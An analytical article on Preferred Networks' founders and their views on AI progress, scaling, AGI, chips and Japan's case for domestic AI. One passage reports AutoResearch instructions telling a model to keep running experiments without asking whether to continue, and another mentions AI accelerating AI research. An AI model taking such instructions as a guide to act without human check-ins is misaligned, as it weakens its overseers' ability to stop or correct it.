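# The founders of Preferred Networks on AI progress, AGI and Japan's role

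## The two founders, their company and where they state their views

Toru Nishikawa and Daisuke Okanohara are Japanese computer scientists who founded Preferred Networks (PFN), a Tokyo company that builds AI chips, computing clusters, language models and AI products. Okanohara is its chief executive and Nishikawa its chairman. Both have commented publicly on where AI is heading and what Japan should build for itself. Part of that debate is whether AI will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Okanohara has written far more than Nishikawa, whose statements are mostly short and mostly about the business.

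### From a search company to AI chips

Nishikawa and Okanohara were graduate students when they and several others started their first company, Preferred Infrastructure, in 2006. It made search engines and other software for handling human language, and Nishikawa ran it. He had placed 19th in the main international university programming contest in 2006, according to the biographies beside the *Co-Founders' Message*. He received a master's degree from the University of Tokyo in 2007, and Okanohara finished a doctorate in computer science there in 2010.

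The search business grew out of one of Okanohara's student projects. In *Transforming AI into an infrastructure that supports society*, a November 2026 interview with the student newspaper Gakusei Shinbun, he recalled that a government-backed programme for young engineers had funded his work three times. He also interned at Google's American headquarters for a month or two, and copied its way of developing products when he came home.

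The founders changed direction because of AlexNet, a neural network that in 2012 recognized images far better than earlier programs. Its method, deep learning, trains networks with many layers on large amounts of data. Nishikawa and Okanohara decided to work only on deep learning. They left search to the older company and founded PFN in March 2014 to apply deep learning to physical industries such as cars, factory robots and materials. Toyota invested 1 billion yen in 2015 and another 10.5 billion in 2017. By the time the podcaster Tim Romero interviewed Okanohara, then executive vice president, PFN had more than 130 employees and a supercomputer that Romero called the most powerful commercial one in Japan.

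Nishikawa was chief executive for more than eleven years. During that time MN-3, a PFN supercomputer that uses the company's own processors, came first three times in the Green500, which ranks supercomputers by energy efficiency. Okanohara led research and later became chief technology officer. On 26 November 2025 Okanohara became chief executive and Nishikawa became chairman. Preferred Networks' *Notice Regarding Title Changes* (2025) gives faster development and better governance as the reasons. Nishikawa wrote there that he would concentrate on medium- and long-term strategy, and Okanohara that his first priority was measurable results for industry and society. Okanohara made his earlier statements as head of technology, but since the change he has also been responsible for sales.

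### What PFN sells, and what its founders stand to gain

PFN has four lines of business. It designs the MN-Core series of AI processors and plans to supply the next one, the MN-Core L1000, in 2027. It builds computing clusters and rents out their capacity as a cloud service. It trains PLaMo, a family of language models with an emphasis on Japanese. It also sells finished products, including Matlantis, which simulates materials atom by atom, a camera system that monitors supermarket shelves, and a small transport robot called Kachaka. PFN developed Matlantis with the energy company ENEOS, and Okanohara also heads the subsidiary that markets it, according to Matlantis' *Daisuke Okanohara* page. Preferred Networks' *Company Factsheet* (2025) calls this structure "vertically integrated". In their joint message, the founders explain that PFN learns from building models what its future chips will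 have to run, and that knowing how chips will develop helps it plan its models.

So when either man argues that Japan should make its own AI, he is arguing for a market in which his company sells. PFN also receives support from the state. Slides from METI, the economy ministry, list PFN and its subsidiary Preferred Elements among the developers whose computing costs the ministry helps to pay. In October 2026 NEDO, a state agency that funds industrial research, chose PFN and the chip designer Tenstorrent for a project on AI processors that combine optical and electronic parts, according to Preferred Networks' *PFN and Tenstorrent Selected for NEDO Project* (2026). Earlier, on 31 August, PFN signed a capital and business alliance with Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. Preferred Networks' *三菱重工とPFN、資本業務提携契約を締結* (2026) mentions the fields of social infrastructure and national security.

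In *Preferred Networks eyes an IPO*, published by the trade paper DIGITIMES on 9 September 2026, Hsiao (2026) reported that PFN was considering a stock market listing because manufacturing AI chips in volume now costs more than designing them. In an early 2025 CNBC interview carried by NBC San Diego, Nishikawa had called a listing one of the company's goals. Okanohara said the timing would depend on when PFN starts selling chips to the world and needs "huge funds", which he guessed was three to five years away. With the L1000 due in 2027, the reported plan fits his reasoning but is slightly earlier than he guessed.

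PFN may soon offer shares, which gives it an incentive to sound confident about demand for its products. The founders' claims therefore need checking against other evidence, but this is no reason to dismiss them. Some of their convictions also predate the incentive. PFN began work on its first AI chip in 2016, six years before ChatGPT, because it wanted to save energy and feared supply problems, Nishikawa told the Reuters reporters Nussey and Uranaka in *Japan startup Preferred Networks designs own AI chips to beat bottleneck*.

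Okanohara also sits on the panel for Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, the government's non-binding guidance for companies that develop, provide or use AI. PFN does all three, so he is helping to shape advice his own company will be expected to follow.

### Language models, compute and scaling laws

Okanohara's views on the pace of AI are hard to follow without some idea of how developers make a language model. A large language model is an AI system that takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and estimates which token comes next. *テキスト生成の仕組み* (Yoshida, 2026), a set of University of Tokyo teaching slides, uses the opening of a Japanese fairy tale as an example. After "once upon a time", the candidates include "in a certain place", "one hot day" and "an old man", and some are more probable than others. The model picks a likely continuation, adds it to the text and repeats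 the step until the answer is complete.

Training uses the same guessing game on existing text. In *AIはどうして急に賢くなったのか、これからどうなるのか*, Kurohashi (2024) uses a sentence about measures against Japan's falling birth rate as an example. The model is given the first words and predicts the next one, then is given the actual word and predicts the one after. The sentence contains every right answer, so nobody has to label the data by hand. After each batch of guesses, the training program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next words more probable. Developers call this broad first stage pretraining. Further training then teaches the model to follow instructions and, in newer systems, to work through a problem before answering.

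All this takes compute, which means the amount of calculation and, more loosely, the machines that supply it. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. A model with 100 billion parameters that reads 2 trillion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations:

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁴

Doubling either the model or the text doubles the bill. Using the finished model costs compute as well, every time somebody asks it something.

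A scaling law describes what a developer gets in return. As the number of parameters, the amount of data and the compute grow together, the model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve. In a simple form, with L for the error and C for compute,

L = a × C⁻ᵇ

where researchers estimate the constants a and b from smaller training runs. Suppose b is 0.05. Ten times the compute then multiplies the error by 10⁻⁰·⁰⁵, or about 0.89, which is a cut of 11%. The next 11% costs ten times as much again. Progress of this kind is reliable, and it gets expensive quickly.

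The curve covers a model's average error in predicting text, not its specific skills. Yoshida's slides treat skills separately and describe "emergent" abilities, which improve abruptly once a model passes a certain size. How abrupt the improvement looks depends partly on how the test is scored, but a company can still forecast its next model's error fairly well without knowing what the model will be able to do.

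### Okanohara's books and columns

Okanohara makes both parts of that point in his book for general readers, *大規模言語モデルは新たな知能か* ("Are large language models a new intelligence?"), which has 132 pages and no formulas. Iwanami published it in June 2023, about seven months after ChatGPT's release, in a series of popular science paperbacks.

The book starts with how quickly ChatGPT succeeded, reaching 100 million monthly users in two months. Okanohara attributes this to language models offering a new kind of general-purpose service, one that could change daily life and could also threaten society. He discusses why language had been so hard for computers, how the new models work, and whether they might help explain how people acquire language. He ends by asking how people should live with such systems.

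Yokota (2023), a former technology editor, highlights two of the book's claims in *横田英史の書籍紹介コーナー*, a review column in a trade association's bulletin. Okanohara argues that little research is as low-risk as work on large language models, because developers can predict the return on their investment. His argument rests on the scaling law, which predicts error, so it also assumes that lower error will lead to something people will pay for. He also warns that even experts misjudge the uses, limits and dangers of these systems, which acquire abilities their designers never planned.

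Some evidence suggests that the book found readers, but there is no sales figure. The National Diet Library's catalogue lists copies in at least nine prefectural libraries, from Hokkaido to Ehime. Audible sells an audiobook edition, though its British listing had no reviews. Yokota recommended the book to readers of a rival title by business journalists, to supplement that title's thin coverage of the technology.

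Okanohara debated the question about human language with specialists. He was an invited discussant in the December 2023 issue of Iwanami's journal *Kagaku*, and in August 2024 the journal printed an email exchange between Okanohara, Takigawa and Orita (2024). Orita asked whether a machine-learning model could ever give linguists the explanations they want, for example of how a child acquires language. Takigawa was doubtful, arguing that engineers build these models to fit the observations, so reproducing the observations does not test a model as it would test an ordinary scientific hypothesis. Takigawa pointed out that speech recognition works well but has not explained how people recognize speech.

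Okanohara's other books are more technical. *ディープラーニングを支える技術* ("The technology behind deep learning") came out in two volumes in 2022. *拡散モデル* ("Diffusion models"), from 2023, covers the mathematics of systems that generate images by learning to remove noise step by step. The University of Tokyo's *An optimal method in diffusion models from a nonequilibrium thermodynamic perspective* (2025) explains a 2025 study he co-authored, which connects the accuracy of diffusion models to trade-offs known from thermodynamics. He has also written a column on new AI research for the magazine *Nikkei Robotics*, and a 2022 book, *AI技術の最前線* ("The frontier of AI technology"), collects many of its instalments.

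His books, columns and blog posts are the best evidence of his reasoning, since he wrote them himself and had room to qualify what he said. But they become dated. The 2023 book came out before models that reason at length before answering, so it can show only what he expected then. His X account, @hillbig, where he summarizes research papers, is more current and shows which results he found worth sharing, and when. Summarizing a paper doesn't mean he endorses it, though, so readers have to separate the paper's claims from his comments.

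### Slides and interviews

Okanohara also posts slides from his talks, which need more careful reading because they preserve his claims and their order but not any qualifications he gave in speech. One deck, *生成AIの進化と未来* (2026) ("The evolution and future of generative AI"), comes from a talk at the Finance Ministry's research institute on 24 April 2026. It opens with a picture generated by a 2013 system and a question to the audience about what it shows. The answer is a horse, and a convincing horse from 2026 follows. In the text underneath, Okanohara writes that image generation made this advance in only ten years, although the dates are thirteen years apart. On another slide he labels machine learning "inductive" and people "deductive", and adds that language models make it possible to learn through language. Taken literally, the contrast is wrong, because people learn from examples all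 the time, and Okanohara may well have said so in the talk.

Fewer sources record Nishikawa's views. The company's biographies credit Okanohara with several books but list none for Nishikawa, so Nishikawa's views have to come from interviews and presentations to ministries. The interviews are mainly about running PFN. He told CNBC that a project takes three to five years to get from joint research to a product on sale, that there are limits to what the company can do in Japan alone, and that the design of Nvidia's processors is not yet "optimal" for generative AI. These remarks are good evidence of his priorities as a manager, but a journalist chose which ones to print, and they are too brief to show how he reasons about AI in general. His ministry presentations have a different slant because he is addressing officials who can fund or buy what PFN makes. Both men signed the joint message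 on the company's website, so it is fair to attribute it to both, but it doesn't show where they differ.

Translation can also introduce errors, especially in numbers. In the English version of the Gakusei Shinbun interview, Okanohara says he believed in AI when few others did because computers had been getting 1.5 times faster every year for decades, so in ten or twenty years they would be "hundreds of millions" of times faster. But at that rate they would be about 58 times faster after ten years and 3,300 times faster after twenty, and it would take some 45 years to reach even one hundred million. The mistake could be Okanohara's, the student interviewers' or the translator's. The interview is still reasonable evidence that he expected computing power to compound and AI to benefit, but not that he expected any particular rate of growth.

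## How AI improves and whether it leads to AGI

Okanohara thinks that training a system to predict the next word also teaches it what the words are about. In an April 2026 talk at the Finance Ministry's research institute, he gave the example of an AI that has read a detective novel up to the moment when the detective exclaims, "I've got it! The culprit is ...". If the AI can predict the next word, he said, it has understood the whole book and worked out the solution. He calls next-word prediction a set of practice problems for intelligence, in which a model learns language and the concepts behind it because it needs them to get the answers right.

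Okanohara used a plainer example at a trade show in May 2024: "So my father and I went to ___ for advice." To fill the gap well, a model needs some information about who the two people are, what has happened to them and where people in that position go for help. He was more careful there, writing that good prediction and understanding coincide "in many respects".

In the detective example, a model can name the culprit without solving the mystery. A model that has seen many such novels can beat chance by naming the least likely suspect, and one that has read a plot summary can recall the name. Both methods reduce prediction error. The example therefore shows why understanding would help a model in training, but not that any model has acquired it.

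In his December 2023 article for *Kagaku*, Okanohara gave some evidence that language models can learn grammar. He described an experiment in which researchers invented a grammar, generated strings of words from it and trained a model only to predict the next word. The model learned the grammar, even when some of the strings broke its rules slightly, and its internal states corresponded to the grammar's structure. The researchers could look for the rules inside the model because they knew them in advance, but nobody has a complete set of rules for Japanese or English. Okanohara also noted that models can handle only so many layers of nesting and that they sometimes memorize small patterns and reuse them.

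### Many small gains

Okanohara describes progress since then as steady. In 2024 and again in 2026, he attributed it to small improvements adding up rather than to big jumps. He gives three causes: the compute used to train AI grows 4.6-fold a year, the training data has reached tens of trillions of characters, and researchers publish several hundred thousand papers a year. His chart shows an index that averages test results in science, programming and mathematics. Like the scaling curve, which is also an average, the index can rise smoothly while single skills jump.

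He estimates that the price of a given level of ability falls even faster, by a factor of 100 to 1,000 a year. At the top of that range, work that costs 10,000 yen today would cost 10 yen next year.

His view of where the gains come from has changed. In the April 2026 slides, he writes that improvement from pretraining is levelling off at its present scale. He cites a December 2024 lecture by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who compared training data to fossil fuel because there is only one internet. This doesn't contradict the scaling law, since a developer who runs out of new text lacks the data needed to keep improving as the law predicts.

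Okanohara expects better data to make up part of the difference. He cites research suggesting that good data can cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of several tens. Language models now do much of the work of improving data by filtering, labeling and writing text. In 2024 he explained that a model can help train a stronger one this way because judging a text is easier than writing it. Judging also takes little compute, he told a language-processing conference that March, because the model has to produce only one token.

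Rewriting text also helps a model retain facts. According to research that Okanohara summarized in May 2024, a language model can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters could hold some 25 gigabytes. But it reaches that density only if its training text states each fact at least 100 times, and ideally 1,000 times, in different words. If the wording never changes, the model memorizes the sentence by rote. Okanohara gave the example that PFN's head office is in Otemachi, a district of Tokyo. Somebody would have to paraphrase that fact 100 times, which an AI can do easily. He warned, though, that generated text adds no new knowledge and only makes existing knowledge easier to learn.

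His other replacement is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts a mathematics problem or writes a program, a checker tests the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to write example solutions. Okanohara says that skill gained on progressively harder problems carries over to other problems, and that performance improves in proportion to the amount of this training. He says developers already use about as much compute for it as for pretraining, and he expects them to use more.

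### The forecasts of 2024

In the spring of 2024 Okanohara made several claims about the future that are specific enough to check, at least in principle.

| Claim | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A phone could run AI at GPT-4's level (24 May 2024) | May 2025 | Past its date, but too loosely worded to score |
| AI can pass nine professional licensing exams (14 May 2024) | May 2027 | Not yet due; he reported passing-level results in two in April 2026 |
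| AI can support half the work of those professions (14 May 2024) | May 2034 | Not yet due |
| Model size is levelling off at 1 to 2 trillion parameters, and may reach 10 trillion (15 March 2024) | No date | Open |
| Scaling alone will probably not give models an understanding of other minds (15 March 2024) | No date | Open |

Okanohara hedged the first claim, writing only that it "would not be strange" if GPT-4-level AI ran on phones within a year. By his own figures, GPT-4 scored 87% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, while Phi-3 mini, a small model with 3.8 billion parameters, scored 69%. GENIAC's *Challengers Taking on Generative AI to Shape the Future* (2025), an interview published by the economy ministry's AI development programme, describes PFN's plan to match its 100-billion-parameter model with one of 8 billion. At four bits per parameter, the smaller model would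 take up 4 gigabytes, which a good phone can hold. But this was a target, and PFN was aiming to match its own model rather than GPT-4. Okanohara named no test or phone, so people could disagree about whether his claim came true.

In slides for an education ministry panel, Okanohara called it a "realistic goal" to develop, within three years, AI that could pass the exams for doctors, lawyers, judicial scriveners, patent attorneys, certified public accountants, tax accountants, social insurance and labour consultants, administrative scriveners and pharmacists. In April 2026 he reported that AI had reached the passing level in the medical and accountancy exams, as well as the University of Tokyo's entrance exam. His slide didn't mention the other professional exams.

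Okanohara told the same panel that language models still lacked the reasoning, specialist knowledge and common sense needed for professional use. Ten days later he gave potential customers at the trade show a more favorable view, saying that AI already had knowledge on a par with experts. That claim is based on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which experts average about 90%, and answering multiple-choice questions is much easier than advising a client. Even so, his two statements about specialist knowledge are hard to reconcile.

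He did warn the panel about a large gap between passing an exam and doing the job. His ten-year goal is therefore research to help AI support these professionals in half their tasks, without replacing them. "Support" could mean anything from checking spelling to drafting a contract. He also offered a version measurable in 2034, in which professionals finish today's work with half the effort.

Okanohara reasoned that developers learn slowly from very large models because each one takes so long to train and test. He thought a design called "mixture of experts" might still push the total number of parameters towards 10 trillion. It uses a small routing network to send each token to a few of many sub-networks, so a developer can add parameters without adding as much computation. It is hard to judge whether models have reached that size, since companies often keep the size of their closed models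 secret. Okanohara's own figure for GPT-4, 1.8 trillion parameters, was an estimate.

He saw a large gap between models and people in understanding other minds, which also hampered the models' use of language, and he doubted that more of the same training would close it. This claim may never be tested cleanly, because developers have since changed the training, as his 2026 slides describe. A model that understands people well would not prove him wrong, because its training would differ in more than scale.

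### From helping researchers to running experiments

Okanohara changed his emphasis most on AI's role in research. In May 2024 he told the education ministry's panel that it was more realistic for AI to support researchers than to do research, with systems that could read papers and graphs, interpret results and help with experiments. He told the trade show that same month that AI was good at handling existing information, but that opening up new worlds would remain a job for people.

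By April 2026 Okanohara was showing officials AutoResearch, software by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which a language model runs experiments on how to train language models. He wrote that a world is coming in which language models improve language-model training on their own while people sleep. He also showed the software's plain-language instructions, which tell the model to keep working until somebody stops it and not to ask whether it should continue, because the human may be asleep.

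The two statements differ partly in scope. In 2024 he was advising a ministry on what to fund across the sciences, while AutoResearch covers research in which every experiment produces a score. Even so, he had moved from describing AI as an assistant to describing AI that runs the whole loop of experiments.

Evidence from late 2026 partly supports him. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic and found that it might be doubling the pace of progress there, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The public can't check much of the evidence for this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much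 of it had several plausible interpretations.

Okanohara's figures for longer tasks also come from this kind of evaluation. He reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded half the time at tasks that take a person 12 hours, and that this length, called a time horizon, was doubling every four months. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that it estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to that time. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how hard the tasks are, so a model with a 12-hour horizon may finish them much sooner than a person would.

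If the doubling continues, the horizon after t months is

12 × 2^(t/4) hours.

Three doublings in a year would turn 12 hours into 96, or twelve eight-hour working days. The result depends heavily on the assumed rate. METR (2026) found a doubling time of about seven months from 2019 to 2025, and at that pace 12 hours would grow to only 39 in a year.

METR published new results on 20 November 2026, seven months after the talk. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the abilities AI research depends on are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America puts the doubling time on METR's earlier chart at four months, which matches Okanohara's figure and is faster than the 2019–2025 trend. It also reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially. Okanohara's formula, counted from the day of his talk, gives a horizon of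 about 40 hours for the date of the new report. METR's updated task set would not cleanly test that number, because the added tasks are more open-ended and take people far longer than the old ones.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside reanalysis, also suggests that METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. The reanalysis allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error of that size would put Okanohara's 12 hours anywhere between 5 and 28 hours.

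On the same slide he makes a stronger claim, that AI can now do anything whose final result can be measured. His own example contradicts this, since those 12-hour tasks have measurable results and the model failed at half of them. A weaker claim, that AI improves fastest where results are easy to check, fits the evidence well. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a promising research question is more like these tasks than like lowering a model's prediction error overnight.

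### Can computers explain human language?

Okanohara made his most ambitious prediction in *Kagaku*, without giving a date. He wrote that the brain computes language, so computers will eventually reproduce humanlike language processing, and that the algorithms by which people understand language will "all become clear".

Okanohara was responding to Norbert Hornstein, an American linguist who had argued in the same issue that ChatGPT is not a model of human language. He agreed that ChatGPT does not currently explain human language and that people learn from far less data. A child hears a few million sentences, by Hornstein's count, while ChatGPT was trained on 300 billion words. Okanohara suggested that innate brain development switches on different kinds of learning at set times, each building on the last, and he expected AI researchers to borrow the idea.

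Hornstein objected that ChatGPT can learn grammatical rules that no human language has. Okanohara replied that neural networks can represent almost any rule, so what matters is which rules they learn from language. He said researchers should look inside the model to find out.

Ichigaku Takigawa, a machine-learning researcher at Kyoto University, wrote the other response to Hornstein. In *Kagaku*'s August 2024 follow-up, Takigawa quoted Okanohara's prediction and said he was sceptical, though he respected such strong convictions for driving the field forward. He compared treating a language model as a scientific model of language to treating an aeroplane as an explanation of how birds fly.

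Part of his reason is that many different rules can fit the same observations. In his *Kagaku* response, Takigawa gave the sequence 2, 4, □, 8. Most people would fill the gap with 6, but the formula n³ − 7n² + 16n − 8 also fits the three given numbers and puts 4 in the gap. A model can likewise match everything people say and still work differently inside. He also doubted that there has to be an explanation simple enough for people to understand.

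Takigawa's objection mostly concerns the second part of Okanohara's prediction. Computers could reproduce human language without anyone learning how people do it. Looking inside the models, as Okanohara proposes, would show how they work, but researchers would still need evidence from people to show that the brain works the same way.

The wider dispute among linguists continues, according to Isono and Kajikawa (2026), who trace part of it to an essay claiming that language models refute Noam Chomsky's approach to language. They also cite Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, who object to setting the models and traditional linguistics against each other.

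### What the founders have said about AGI

Neither founder defines AGI, gives a date for it or calls it desirable in the slides, interviews and articles discussed here. Okanohara's 2024 and 2026 slides never mention it. In his *Kagaku* article, the term appears only in the reference list, in the title of a GPT-4 paper he cites for the model's ability to summarize, reason abstractly and use tools. The goal he describes for AI, for example in his interview with Gakusei Shinbun, is to make it part of society's infrastructure, like electricity and water.

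Some of his other statements are narrower than forecasts of AGI, though they may sound like them. One of his 2026 slides is headed "AI is already smarter than people in many fields", and the evidence on it is exam results. His prediction about reproducing human language doesn't cover other intellectual work. The time-horizon trend comes largely from software tasks, and no number of hours on it marks the point where AI matches people in general.

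Nishikawa has said even less, and the message he signed with Okanohara doesn't mention AGI. In it, they write about the exponential evolution of computers and what it can do for industry. While chief executive, Nishikawa wrote in slides for the communications ministry that new kinds of AI were doubling the need for compute every three to four months. That is growth of 8 to 16 times a year, well above the 4.6 times that Okanohara gave in 2026, though Nishikawa took his figure from an older OpenAI chart. He predicted that AI would become the centre of many kinds of computing. His examples included realistic computer animation, which used to take several months to a year and could now take a day, and a simulation of 4,880 atoms that took 35 minutes instead of several centuries.

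## Computing power, domestic AI and Japan's position

Nishikawa has argued since at least 2017 that computing power decides who leads in AI. He made this argument to officials in August of that year, at a symposium run by the economy ministry and its research institute. In *IoTのエンジンとなるディープラーニング* (2017), he wrote that a company needs training data on an unprecedented scale and overwhelmingly powerful computers if it is to lead an industry with AI. He added that trained models are easy to copy, so a company that comes second gains no competitive advantage.

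PFN looked to industrial machines for data because a robot keeps producing data as long as it has electricity. Sending all this data to a distant data centre would overload the network, so PFN wanted to process much of it close to the machines.

Nishikawa's point about copying has held up only in part. In his April 2026 talk, Okanohara said that Chinese companies imitate American models within months and release the results as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Copying is easy, as Nishikawa said, but that also shortens the leader's advantage, and the companies that came second are competing well.

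In the same 2017 slides, Nishikawa complained that officials were discussing deep learning together with AGI, whose feasibility was not yet in sight. If fear of AI led Japan to restrict deep learning, he wrote, the country would only lose competitiveness.

By 2023 he was also worried about electricity. In his slides for the communications ministry, he pointed out that one Nvidia H100 processor could draw 700 watts and that a single server now used at least as much power as a household. Air cooling can't remove that much heat from so little space, so data centres would have to switch to water. He also saw an opportunity for renewable energy, because operators can move some AI calculations to hours when power is plentiful, while most data-centre work has to run when users want it. He admitted that the technology for doing this was not yet good enough.

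Concerns about energy and supply had already led PFN to design its own processors. It developed the MN-Core with Junichiro Makino, a professor at Kobe University. According to Asia Business Outlook, the chips use less power partly because software does some of the work that hardware usually does. An ordinary processor has circuits that control where data moves as a program runs. If software schedules these movements in advance, the chip can use more of its electricity for arithmetic.

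PFN designs its own chips but still risks being unable to obtain them. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures both the MN-Core and the MN-Core 2, so PFN has to compete for factory capacity abroad. It has a preliminary agreement with the Japanese chipmaker Rapidus and the cloud company Sakura Internet to work towards domestic AI infrastructure.

Fan and Howarth reported in *Sayonara Nvidia* that Nishikawa described Nvidia as PFN's main rival. However, some customers may end up using both companies' chips. In November 2026, PFN and the American company MangoBoost agreed to test PFN's coming MN-Core L series together with GPUs, the type of processor Nvidia sells, according to 日本時事新聞's *PFN、米MangoBoostとAI推論で基本合意* (2026).

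### Stacking memory on the processor

PFN is designing the L series to run trained models, where memory often limits speed more than arithmetic does. To produce each token, the processor has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, along with stored results for the text so far. In March 2024 Okanohara estimated that, without special measures, a processor uses only a few percent of its capacity when running a language model, compared with up to 40% in training.

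Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters of one byte each and the memory delivers 3,000 gigabytes a second. For a single user the speed limit is

3,000 GB per second ÷ 100 GB per token = 30 tokens per second,

however fast the processor calculates. An operator can serve many users each time the processor reads the parameters, but Okanohara noted that this often makes them wait longer for the first word. Faster memory raises the limit itself.

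Most AI processors, including Nvidia's, sit beside stacks of fast memory called HBM. Groq and Cerebras build an even faster kind of memory into the processor, but it holds less. PFN plans to stack memory chips directly on top of the processor, so data travels a very short distance. DRAM, the memory in these chips, tolerates heat badly, but Okanohara says PFN can stack it this way because its processors use so little power. He promises several times the bandwidth of HBM, ten times the performance of a GPU for the same price, and large models running on a workstation.

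These targets are for a product that is already late. In November 2024, Fukuda (2024), a PFN vice president, said the first chip in the series, the L1000, would be released in 2026. In April 2026, Okanohara gave the date as 2027, and the series was still in development in November 2026. MN-3's first places in the Green500 show that PFN can design efficient processors, but that ranking uses a standard numerical calculation, which stresses a chip differently from a language model. Preferred Networks announced that it will also work on stacked memory in its five-year, state-funded project with Tenstorrent.

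### What a gigawatt of computing could earn

Okanohara describes an AI data centre as a "token factory" that turns electricity into something customers pay for. He took his main estimate from a talk at Nvidia's 2026 developer conference. A data centre that draws one gigawatt and holds a million GPUs could produce 23 trillion tokens a day. At $6 per million tokens, that gives

(23 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶) × $6 = $138 million a day,

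or about $50 billion a year. Each GPU would have to produce some 266 tokens a second around the clock, and the operator would have to sell every one. This is also revenue, from which the operator still has to pay for a million GPUs.

The result depends most on the price. Okanohara's range runs from $0.10 to $25 per million tokens, so the same output could earn from $0.8 billion to $210 billion a year. If prices fall a hundredfold a year, which is the low end of his estimate, $6 worth of tokens would sell for 6 cents a year later. Annual revenue would then drop to $0.5 billion unless the data centre produced far more tokens or ran better models. He called the figures a rough guide that varies with price and model.

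The other large assumption is that there will be enough demand. He estimates that large AI services sell about 10 trillion tokens a day to outside customers, less than half of what this one data centre would produce. He still expects supply to remain the constraint, mainly because of demand for AI in programming. He calculates that if a tenth of the world's 26 million programmers paid $8 an hour for AI help throughout their working day, they would spend 7.5 trillion yen a year, the same $50 billion. But programmers in the United States can afford $8 an hour much more easily than those in India, where 3.4 million of the 26 million live.

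The $6 price may be too high, because another of Okanohara's slides puts electricity at 10% of spending on AI. One gigawatt for a day is 24 million kilowatt-hours, or about one kilowatt-hour per million tokens. If a kilowatt-hour costs 20 yen, electricity accounts for only about 2% of the 900 yen that a million tokens would bring in at his exchange rate. For electricity to account for 10%, the price would have to be about $1.30 per million tokens, and the data centre would then earn about $11 billion a year.

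Okanohara concludes that tokens per unit of electricity matter most. This holds at any price if power limits the data centre, and it supports Nishikawa's case for efficient chips. Okanohara also thinks some customers will pay extra for tokens from a particular country, and that very fast or reliable service could sell for several times to several tens of times the normal price.

### The case for domestic AI

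Okanohara argues for domestic AI, meaning models, chips and data centres developed and run in Japan. He begins with four objections to building Japanese models. Anyone can pay to use the leading American models, which are not very expensive for what they do. Many good open-weight models are available, such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Nemotron. A leading model costs tens to hundreds of billions of yen to build. Even then, it may turn out worse than the open-weight ones.

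He gives six reasons to build anyway. Most are stronger arguments against relying on a closed American model than against downloading an open-weight one.

| Okanohara's reason | Would a downloaded foreign model do? |
|---|---|
| Japan keeps access if foreign companies change their terms | Yes, but newer versions might stop coming |
| Japanese developers keep their know-how | Partly; adapting a model teaches them less than training one from scratch |
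| Organizations can process secrets without sending them abroad | Yes, on their own computers |
| Users can avoid the bias of a particular state or ideology | It depends on the model |
| Less money flows abroad | Partly; users save the model fee but still need foreign chips |
| The model preserves Japanese language and social norms | Partly, after further training on Japanese text |

Okanohara cites a dispute between the US Defense Department and the AI company Anthropic as evidence that access can fail. During the dispute, the government temporarily labelled Anthropic's Claude a supply-chain risk. He also mentions a proposal in Washington to require countries that buy AI chips in bulk to invest in the United States. Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model because of the model's hacking ability, and Okanohara expected many later models to stay private too. As of December 2026, American companies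 still sell very capable models but keep stronger ones to themselves.

Other governments have similar worries. In *世界が再注目、実現に動き出すソブリン AI*, a report for the Daiwa Institute of Research, Tanabe (2025) defines sovereign AI as the ability to develop and run AI on one's own data and technology while depending as little as possible on outsiders. She lists security, technical independence, domestic industry and cultural fit among the motives, and notes that the EU and South Korea are also investing in their own models.

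There is some evidence for Okanohara's concern about bias. Furuta reported in *日本は「土俵にいない」* (2026) that Kazuki Jinnai of the civic group Code for Japan had asked several models about disputes involving China. Answers from the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi often took China's side, while those from Claude and Gemini rarely did. Kimi denied nine times out of ten that human rights abuses were taking place in Xinjiang when asked in Chinese, and always refused to answer when asked in Japanese or English.

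The same study suggests that building a Japanese model would solve only part of the problem. Japan's foreign and defence ministries block the bots that AI systems use to read websites. On newer disputes, the models hardly ever cited Japanese government pages, and their answers leaned towards China. A Japanese model that searched the web would be blocked too, and the ministries could lift the block without training a model. Okanohara's aims also conflict, since a model trained to uphold Japanese social norms is not free of national bias.

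A model's origin may matter less in everyday use. An expert interviewed in Murata's *「どの国のモデルか」は本質ではない* (2026) argued that a model's country of origin is not the essential issue. *ソブリンAI実現に向けて再び立ちはだかる「旧来の課題」* (ITmedia, 2026) attributes most of the trouble companies have in adopting AI to scattered data and dependence on particular technologies. Switching to a Japanese model would not fix either problem.

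### The digital deficit

Japan's digital deficit is how much more it pays other countries for digital services than it earns from them. Tanabe (2024) warned in *IT 関連政策から読み解く日本の DX* that the deficit was growing and that dependence on foreign technology could speed up the outflow. Okanohara estimates that only 20 to 30% of Japan's spending on AI stays in the country, and that most of it goes abroad even when the data centre is in Japan.

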